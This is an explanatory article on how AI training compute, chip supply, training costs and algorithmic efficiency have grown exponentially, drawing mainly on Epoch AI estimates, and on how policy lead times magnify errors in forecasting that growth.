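# Exponential growth in AI and the difficulty of planning policy around it

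## Growth rates, doubling times and lead times

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. Since about 2020, several of the quantities behind artificial intelligence have grown roughly this way, including the computing power developers use to build their largest systems. On some scales, the abilities of those systems have too. The institutions that respond to AI move more slowly. A statute, a budget or a power line takes years to go from decision to effect, and the people who plan it mostly have in mind the technology that existed when they started. Legal scholars call technology's tendency to outrun the law the pacing problem.

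How far a policy response falls behind is easy to calculate from the growth rate and the delay. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the right quantity to measure and estimating its growth rate accurately.

### Training, compute and benchmarks

An AI model is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, developers run examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that grew out of the 2023 government summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, describes the main stages of developing and using a model. Pre-training comes first and uses the most computing power, taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of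 thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. Inference is the computation that happens each time somebody uses the finished model.

"Compute" is the field's shorthand for computational resources, meaning chips and the software and buildings around them. Researchers measure training compute, the compute used to train a model, as a total number of floating-point operations (FLOP). Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a 1 with 26 zeros after it.

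A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that different models can be compared. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. The label passes to newer models as they are released, so a trend line for frontier models connects a series of different systems.

### Growth factors and doubling times

Suppose a quantity starts at N₀ and multiplies by g every year. After t years it has reached

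N(t) = N₀ × g^t

The number g is the growth factor. The doubling time D carries the same information in another form: it is the time after which g^D equals 2, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

D = ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Nothing in either formula requires the growth to be fast. Savings at 3% interest grow exponentially and take 23 years to double.

The rates in AI are much higher. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown by 5× a year since 2020. The doubling time is therefore ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.693 / 1.609 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every 9 months. The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 1.49× a year since 2023, doubling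 every 1.7 years. Some writers express growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In those units, the three rates are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.17 a year.

Shortcuts that work for interest rates are inaccurate at such high growth rates. A growth factor of 5 is an increase of 400% a year. The rule of 70, which divides 70 by the percentage growth to get the doubling time, would give about two months for training compute instead of five. Dividing 400% by twelve gives 33% a month, which would compound to more than 30× a year. The monthly rate that compounds to 5× is about 14%.

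On an ordinary chart, a quantity that grows 5× a year looks nearly flat and then rises steeply at the end, because each year's value is much larger than all the earlier ones. Researchers therefore plot such data on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A constant growth factor then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a larger g. If the line becomes less steep, the growth factor has fallen, though the quantity may still be increasing by more each year than it did before.

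Researchers also use the straight line to estimate doubling times. The usual method, described in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), is to take the logarithm of every data point, fit a line by least squares, and convert its slope into a doubling time. These estimates are uncertain. For example, the paper's six yearly totals for private investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, give a doubling time of 11.3 months, with a confidence interval of 7.9 to 20.1 months.

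When several trends feed into one quantity, their growth factors multiply. Training compute grows about 5× a year because developers use more chips, use better chips, and train for longer. Training time has grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. More and better chips must account for the remaining 3.6×, since 1.4 × 3.6 is about 5. If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would still grow 3.6× a year and double every six and a half months.

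The same rule applies to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency rises as developers need less training compute to reach a fixed level of ability. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that it improves by 2× to 6× a year. Combined with 5× annual growth in training compute, this means effective compute grows by 10× to 30× a year, provided the efficiency gains hold at every scale.

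### Which unit is exponential?

The claim that training compute grows exponentially is about as solid as the FLOP counts behind it, because zero FLOP means no computation and twice as many FLOP means twice as much computation. AI ability has no such natural unit, so whether it grows exponentially depends on the measure used.

The simplest measure of AI progress is the percentage of benchmark tasks that a model gets right. This can't exceed 100%, so scores on a single benchmark tend to flatten into an S-shaped (logistic) curve whatever the underlying progress looks like. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) recounts that METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced its time horizon measure to avoid this problem.

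METR had software engineers attempt a set of programming tasks, recorded how long they took, and ran AI systems on the same tasks. A system's time horizon is how long humans take on the tasks that it completes with 50% probability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, a horizon of 4 minutes on METR's current set of 228 tasks. Later models have horizons of hours, and the growth has been exponential.

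The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also measures AI progress. It combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, using a statistical model that estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the pattern of results. The leading models' scores have risen in a straight line, at 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, so a model at 154 is not "10% more capable" than one at 140.

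The index suggests steady progress and the time-horizon chart suggests an explosion, yet they largely describe the same systems over the same months. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that ratio still holds, a steady 14 points a year on the index corresponds to 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold yearly increase in task length. The index is therefore close to a logarithm of the time horizon. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) converts time horizons to logarithms before it looks for a change of pace. An exponential curve on that logarithmic scale would mean that task length was growing as the exponential of an exponential.

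Although the time horizon is measured in minutes and hours, equal multiples of it may not represent equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes, while elsewhere its relation to the logarithm of human time is close to a straight line. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same height on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

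The most useful unit for planning a response is the one most closely related to the decision being made. Task length is a reasonable choice for questions about paid work, because employers buy labour by the hour. Neither scale is much help to a regulator who wants to know when models will be able to do a particular dangerous thing.

### Inputs, abilities and effects

The choice of unit matters even more because "AI progress" can mean three different things: inputs such as compute and data, the abilities that benchmarks measure, or the effects on the economy and people's lives. These change at different rates. Training compute has kept to its 5× trend since 2020, but the index rises 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the older kind of model. The pace of measured ability more than doubled without a matching jump in the growth of training compute, so someone tracking only compute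 would have missed the change.

Effects lag further behind, and the delay varies by field. Bengio and colleagues report that AI coding assistants came into wide use among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and the training of doctors. They also report that experts disagree about whether such gaps will close as firms see rivals benefit, or persist because organisations take years to adapt whatever the technology does. If policymakers misjudge the speed of adoption, their rules may come too early or prove too weak.

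### The lead-time factor

The lead time L is the delay between deciding on a response and the response taking effect. While the delay lasts, a quantity with doubling time D goes through L/D doublings, so it grows by a factor of

2^(L/D)

which is the same number as g^L. Suppose an agency starts to write a rule about a quantity that grows 5× a year, and the rule takes three years to pass through drafting, consultation and adoption. After one year the quantity is 5 times its starting size, after two years 25 times, and on the day the rule takes effect 125 times. That is almost exactly seven doublings. Half of the final amount arrives in the last 5.2 months, when the text has probably long been settled.

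Here are the three growth rates from Epoch AI's dashboard, applied over four delays. The 2.1-year delay is Epoch AI's figure for the time needed to build a one-gigawatt data centre.

| Growth factor | Doubling time | 1 year | 2.1 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49× | 1.7 years | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| 2.5× | 9 months | 2.5 | 6.8 | 16 | 98 |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 5 | 29 | 125 | 3,125 |

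The growth factor applies only to the quantity it was calculated from. A 125-fold rise in training compute does not make models 125 times more capable or dangerous. At the present pace, ECI scores would rise 42 points in three years, a little over twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. That is a large change, but it is measured in points and cannot be read as a multiple of capability.

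Because the doubling time is in the exponent, an error in it distorts a three-year forecast more than a proportional error in the starting level. If the agency underestimates today's level by half, the final figure is also off by a factor of two, 250 instead of 125. If the level is right but the true doubling time is twice as long as the agency believed, 10.3 months instead of 5.2, the quantity grows only about 11-fold in three years, the square root of the forecast growth. If the true doubling time is half as long, the quantity grows 15,625-fold, the square of the forecast growth.

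Errors of that size are common. The confidence interval for the doubling time of investment in generative AI runs from 7.9 to 20.1 months, which implies growth of between 3.5-fold and 24-fold over three years.

The formula depends only on the ratio L/D, so halving the lead time has the same effect as doubling the doubling time. For a quantity that grows 5× a year, an agency that finishes in 18 months instead of three years faces an 11-fold change instead of a 125-fold one. At that rate, even a limit set at ten times today's largest value would be reached in about 17 months.

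A rule also has to work for some years after it takes effect, so the exponent must include this planning horizon as well as the lead time. If the rule takes three years to write and should then hold for five, a quantity that grows fivefold a year will reach about 390,000 (5^8) times its starting value by the rule's last day.

That figure assumes a constant growth factor for eight years, but growth factors change, so it is not a forecast. Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing power sold each quarter grew roughly 6× in 2023 and has grown 2.5× a year since. If growth in training compute also slowed, to 2.5× a year after one more year at 5×, training compute would grow 5 × 2.5 × 2.5, or about 31×, over three years. An agency that had planned for three years at 5×, or 125×, would have overestimated growth by a factor of four.

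## Counts of AI chips, training compute and spending

Forecasts over several years depend mostly on the growth factor, so it matters how well researchers know it. AI companies publish little of the information needed to estimate it. Epoch AI fills the gaps from company accounts, technical papers, satellite images and press reports. Its main estimates as of late 2026 are below. Each interval is a 90% confidence interval.

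| Quantity | Growth factor | Interval | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× | 4× to 6× | since 2020 |
| Length of training runs | 1.4× | 1.3× to 1.5× | since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | not given | since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.36× to 1.66× | since 2023 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | not given | not given |

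Over three years, the interval for training compute runs from 64-fold to 216-fold growth.

### Estimating the compute behind a model

The most reliable way to estimate training compute is to count the arithmetic operations (FLOP). For a language model, the count depends on the number of weights and the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. Processing a token takes about two FLOP per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-3, its 2020 model, had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by six gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 3 × 10^23.

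When a developer keeps those numbers secret, an outsider can work from the hardware instead:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice. It stays well below 1 because chips spend time waiting for data. Suppose a developer announces a cluster of 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. If the whole cluster trains one model for 100 days at 40% utilisation, it uses about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

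Outsiders usually know the size of the cluster better than the other terms. Epoch AI, which tracks the largest AI data centres, finds that the record computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A site's capacity limits how much compute a developer could have used there, but a company may divide a site among several projects. If it publishes neither the training time nor the utilisation, the estimator has to borrow typical values from other models of the same period. In the example, a run of 60 to 120 days at 30% to 50% utilisation gives 1.6 × 10^26 to 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The top of that range is 3.3 times the bottom, which is about nine months of growth at 5× a year.

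### How firm is the 5× trend?

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that the growth rate of training compute depends heavily on which models are counted. Training compute for all notable language models grew 9.5× a year between June 2017 and May 2024. Among the ten largest language models at any time, growth slowed around mid-2020 to 5.0× a year, with an interval of 3.1× to 7.3×. Growth probably slowed because language models had started small and grown unusually fast until they caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds.

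Growth in training compute for the ten largest models of all kinds slowed to 4.2× a year after 2018. This estimate excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from Google DeepMind that used most of their training compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the estimate to 3.3×. Over three years, that changes the forecast from 74-fold growth to 36-fold, and a confidence interval calculated after choosing whether to include them does not account for this uncertainty.

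The study also checked whether a steady growth rate would have predicted the training compute of later models. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 4× a year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023, and 5× a year gives 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25. This test is limited because the growth rates came from data that included GPT-4, and the GPT-4 figure is itself an estimate. Rates based only on models released before GPT-3 range from 3.2× to 6.9× a year, which would have put GPT-4 between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

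The newest data points on training compute are the least reliable. The largest known training run in a summary of findings by Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, released the model in July 2025. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record grew about 1,700-fold in five years, or 4.3× a year. Growth of 5× a year from GPT-3 would have reached about twice Grok 4's total. Companies have released stronger models since, and if any of them used more compute, Grok 4's training run is no longer the largest. Missing estimates for the largest models would lower the measured growth rate, while wrong estimates for models whose developers don't disclose their compute could raise or lower it.

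A change in the growth rate of training compute would be hard to detect soon after it happened. Using just over two years of data, from February 2022 to May 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models grew 4.4× a year, with an interval of 1.5× to 11.8×.

### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Epoch AI has split the growth in training compute since 2018 by fitting a separate trend to each term in the hardware formula:

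| Source of growth | Growth factor | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | 27% |

Because the three factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is calculated from its logarithm. Their product is about 3.6×, somewhat less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly for training compute over the same period. The figures differ because training time and chip count are known for partly different sets of models. Utilisation may also have improved, by about 1.1× a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out of the breakdown.

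Epoch AI later analysed 38 large language models and found that training time had grown 1.4× a year since 2020, a little slower than in the longer record. If chips continued to get faster at 1.41× a year, the number of chips per run must have grown about 2.5× a year for training compute to grow 5×. Chip numbers would then account for more than half of the growth. Developers can't extend training runs indefinitely, since a run that takes too long finishes on outdated chips and methods.

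The speed of individual chips has grown at about the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, or grows about 1.41× a year. Training compute has grown far faster, by an estimated 4.1× a year for notable models between 2010 and May 2024, according to Epoch AI. Over fourteen years, that rate multiplies compute by about 380 million, compared with 128 for transistor counts under Moore's law. Training compute grew at a markedly different rate before 2010, and Epoch AI raises the possibility that its growth has been accelerating smoothly over the longer run. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware.

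Two training runs of 10^26 FLOP count the same even if one uses much better methods and data, or if one produces a model that its developer abandons. Even so, Epoch AI's 2024 study calls compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities. It attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade to larger scale, though a count of FLOP would miss the other third.

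### Chips sold

Chip sales cover the whole industry, including companies that publish nothing about their models. Sales estimates start from financial figures. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes a different method for each manufacturer, depending on what that company discloses.

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter. That revenue was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023, $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after. You et al. divide each quarter's revenue among chip models, using the company's comments to investors, and then divide each model's share by its estimated price.

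The result can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He put sales of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, at 4 million chips for $100 billion outside China through October 2025, or $25,000 a chip. The revenue model of You and colleagues gives about $126 billion, which would mean 5 million chips at Huang's average price or 4.2 million at $30,000. The sales count could therefore be off by a quarter even for the best-documented chip.

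Other manufacturers disclose less. Google buys its own chips, called TPUs, through the chip designer Broadcom. You and colleagues infer that it spent roughly $12 billion on them in 2025, then estimate the price of each chip from the cost of its parts and Broadcom's likely profit margin. For Amazon, they start from a count of about 1.3 million chips at two data centres built for Anthropic, based on satellite images and company statements, and assume these are about half of the total. For Huawei, they rely on outside estimates, which vary widely. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000.

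Epoch AI then converts all the chips to a common measure of computing power and adds them up. Its data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others, so the growth rate of roughly 6× in 2023 is based mainly on Nvidia and Google. That growth followed the release of ChatGPT and came largely from Nvidia's new H100 chip.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could be a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had started shipping Rubin, its next generation, but had recorded no revenue from it by the quarter ending in July 2026. Sales can jump when a new chip arrives. The total computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose by about 65%.

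The 2.5× rate also depends on measuring chips by the arithmetic they can do. When a trained model runs as an agent on a long task, memory and the connections between chips also matter. Using an index that includes both, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity alone grew 2.6×. Chips enter the sales data when a manufacturer sells them, which may be months before a data centre switches them on.

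Training compute has been growing faster than the supply of new chips. Excluding growth from longer runs, the computing power used for a frontier training run has grown about 3.6× a year, compared with 2.5× for chips sold. If both rates hold, the largest runs will take up a growing share of new chips, which can't continue indefinitely. That share still had some room to grow at the end of 2025, when the five AI developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's total, according to Epoch AI.

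### The price of compute and the cost of training

Epoch AI measures performance per dollar by adding up the peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and dividing by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that sell in large numbers count for more. The 1.49× rate is the trend over the twelve quarters from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, but performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

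Cost-effectiveness also grew 1.49× a year in a much longer comparison, covering nine years. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as much computation, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Both calculations use manufacturers' peak specifications, and real performance depends on software, memory and the type of work. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer.

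Falling prices have offset only part of the growth in compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models grew 2.4× a year from 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0× to 3.1×. These costs are amortised, meaning that each training run is charged only for the part of the chips' useful life that it uses. For models such as GPT-4, the largest expenses were chips and staff, at tens of millions of dollars each, while energy was only 2% to 6% of the total. If the trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

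Epoch AI's current estimate of growth in training costs is higher, at 3.5× a year, but it is consistent with the group's other figures. Epoch estimates that training compute grows 5× a year and that each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, which together imply that costs rise about 3.4× a year.

### Spending by individual companies

Compute spending at individual companies has grown just as steeply. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

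Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public allows a rough check. According to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026), the company's spending on computing power fell from 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, while quarterly revenue rose from $376 million to $11.6 billion. Compute spending therefore grew from about $0.9 billion to $5.6 billion a quarter, which is again about 4× a year. It then rose to nearly $10 billion in the next quarter, much faster than that trend, though part of the increase may come from a broader definition of spending.

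Spending can grow faster than computing power. Anthropic has been paying higher prices for scarce capacity, so some of its extra spending buys no extra compute. Estimates of the hardware each company uses avoid this problem but are very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind's computing power at the end of 2025 was equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s. The range is wide because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

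Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic also account differently for sales of access to their models through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic records all the revenue from these sales and pays for the computing power behind them. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the computing power, so its spending figures for those years leave out some of the computing used to run its models.

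## Estimates of algorithmic efficiency from past models and from experiments

FLOP counts don't measure how efficiently developers use compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet it scores substantially higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, because of better training methods and data. Epoch AI estimates from this comparison that the training compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. Estimates from other models and methods range from under 2× to 60× a year.

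### Effective compute as a shifted curve

Suppose a developer trains several models of different sizes with one recipe (a fixed set of methods and data) and plots each model's ability against the logarithm of its training compute. On a scale such as the ECI, the points lie close to a straight line. A better recipe moves the line left, because a model reaches the same ability with less compute. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If the new recipe needs a third of the compute, the gain is 3×. A training run of 10^26 FLOP then has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, because the old recipe would have needed that much compute to match the model.

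Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper whose method underlies the ECI, write the line as

C = k × ln F + b

where C is ability, F is training compute, k is the slope and b is the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year and k stays the same, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

The equation assumes that all recipes have the same slope. If a new recipe also makes the line steeper, its advantage grows with the amount of compute, so the gain can't be expressed as a single number. Researchers call such a change a scale-dependent improvement.

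### Estimates from past models

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, and co-authors published the best-known estimate in 2024, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected data on language models released between 2012 and 2023, including each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. They then fitted an equation in which loss falls as the number of weights, the amount of training text and the calendar year increase. They measured algorithmic progress as the improvement associated with the year, after accounting for weights and training text.

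"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a gain of 2.8× a year (range 1.8× to 5.3×), which compounds to about 22,000× over the period studied. The estimate covers only pre-training. A later interval based on updated data is much wider, at 1.5× to 64× a year.

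The equation gives every developer the same algorithmic efficiency in the same year, although some have better methods than others. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this biases the estimate of algorithmic progress. Developers test their methods in small experiments before deciding how large a model to train, so the quality of their methods affects how much data they use. If the companies with the best methods also train on the most data, the calculation attributes part of the benefit of those methods to data, and the estimate is too low. If those companies can stay ahead with less data, the estimate is too high.

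Whitfill's evidence suggests that the published estimate is too high. In controlled experiments, where the methods stay fixed, the exponent relating loss to the amount of data is about 0.37, but the 2024 study put it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has this exponent in its denominator, so if bias caused the whole gap, the true growth rate would be about a ninth of the published one. Because the rate is logarithmic, 2.8× a year would fall to about 1.12×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure, since the two results could differ for many other reasons. Ho's team attributed the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

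To avoid the bias, Whitfill suggests experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or historical data in which something unrelated to the quality of a company's methods changed how much compute it used. In 2025, Ho and colleagues instead measured the slope k only among models that share a recipe, which helps to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average slope was 0.168, and the recipe quality of frontier models rose by 0.297 a year, which gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. But the slope varied a good deal between generations. Llama 2's slope of 0.20 gives 4× a year, while Llama 3.1's slope of 0.12 gives 20×. When the slope is flatter, extra compute explains less of the observed improvement and better recipes explain more. With statistical error included, the range is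 1× to 50×.

Other researchers pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. The estimate depends heavily on the chosen level. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated that the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, a gain of 2.9× a year. The compute needed to classify 88% correctly, close to the best result at the time, halved every 0.67 months, a gain of about 250,000× a year.

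Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) applied this approach to language models from 2023 to 2025. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with an index of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The estimated efficiency gain averaged about 60× a year, weighted across ability levels, with a median of 16×. Scher expected a 20× gain the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

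These rates measure how fast developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached. Catching up is easier than going first, partly because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and needed 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute spent on the larger model. A fast catch-up rate matters to a regulator who wants to know how soon many developers will have a dangerous ability, but it is weak evidence about how fast the best models improve.

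With only a few models at each capability level, estimates of the yearly efficiency gain can also be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a factor of about 244 million a year.

### Prices, and a best guess

Prices can be used to measure efficiency without knowing how much compute went into training, but they reflect the cost of using a model rather than training it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated in *The Price of Progress* what it cost to run various models on standard benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

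Cheaper chips and stronger competition explain part of that fall. To remove the effect of competition, the team looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, leaving sellers little room for high profit margins. It then divided out the fall in hardware prices, about 30% a year. That left a gain of about 3× a year, with 90% confidence intervals of 1.5× to 6.8× on a test of graduate-level science questions and 1.4× to 7.9× on competition mathematics. The result depends on counting only the best-value models. When the team included every open-weight model in its data, it found no measurable gain on the science test.

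Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that this 3× matches the 2.8× from 2024 by coincidence and so does not confirm it. On this account, the cost of using models fell mainly because companies distilled ever better large models into small, cheap ones, which has little to do with how efficiently anyone trains a large model.

In a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guessed that algorithmic efficiency grows about 10× a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

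| Basis of the estimate | What it measures | Growth factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted equation, 2012–2023 | Pre-training | 2.8× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Slopes of Llama models | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Compute needed to catch up, 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | 16× (median), 60× (weighted mean) | not given |
| Prices of open-weight models, 2024–2025 | Use of finished models | 3× | 1.4× to 7.9× |
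| Ho's best guess, 2026 | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Over three years, Ho's interval runs from 8× to 125,000×, against 64× to 216× for training compute.

Most of the uncertainty comes from missing data, since developers often keep training compute secret and few benchmarks stay useful for years. The uncertainty is greatest for post-training, because companies publish almost nothing about how much compute it takes, and the gains may be large. Epoch AI estimates that the move to reasoning models improved results on some benchmarks about as much as a 10× increase in compute would have.

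The boundary between better methods and more compute is also unclear. Byrnes gives the example of a company whose chip utilisation drops from 60% to 40% when it adds chips, until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might record a 1.5× gain in efficiency, while an outsider would see only more compute at the usual utilisation. Multiplying the company's efficiency gain by the outsider's figure for compute growth would count the gain twice. Byrnes suspects that this double counting inflates the figure of 4× a year that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025.

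Ho also doubts that better algorithms alone can produce gains of 10× a year. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's recipe would be about a million times as efficient. The two designs do not look different enough to account for a gain that large.

### Testing innovations one at a time

Experiments can separate the effect of a method from the effect of compute, because the researcher controls both. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find where the 22,000× came from. They began with a small Transformer, the design most language models now use, with 3.6 million weights. They swapped one modern component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, adjusted the learning rate and measured how much more compute the model needed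 to reach the same loss.

The gains were small. Better normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A better optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, cut it by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

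The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from LSTM to Transformer, gave a predicted advantage of 21.7×, but the measured advantage was 7.9×. They suggest that components work best in the designs they were built for, as a Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Swapping single parts therefore makes each one look more important than it was.

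Some innovations are hard to test in small models, so the team took estimates for them from other research: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9× gives about 76×, which is 290 times smaller than the 22,000× the team was trying to explain.

### The extrapolation to large models

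To close the gap, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether some innovations become more valuable as compute grows. They trained Transformers and LSTMs over a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights, and fitted a curve to each:

L − 1.9 = A × F^(−α)

Here L is the loss, F is training compute, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α sets how quickly extra compute reduces the loss. It was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

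Because of this small difference in exponents, the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles whenever compute grows tenfold. It was 7.9× at a loss that small models reach easily and 29× at a lower loss within the range of the experiments. It was 77× at the compute levels of 2017, based on the fitted curves. By contrast, removing most of the later, smaller refinements from the modern Transformer barely changed its exponent.

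The team used a calculation to identify one more improvement that depends on scale. In 2020, Kaplan and co-authors published a rule under which developers put most extra compute into more weights. In 2022, Hoffmann and co-authors used a model called Chinchilla to show that weights and training text should grow at the same rate. The two rules give similar results for small models but different results for large ones. The calculation assumes that developers followed the 2020 rule until 2022, which is uncertain for many models.

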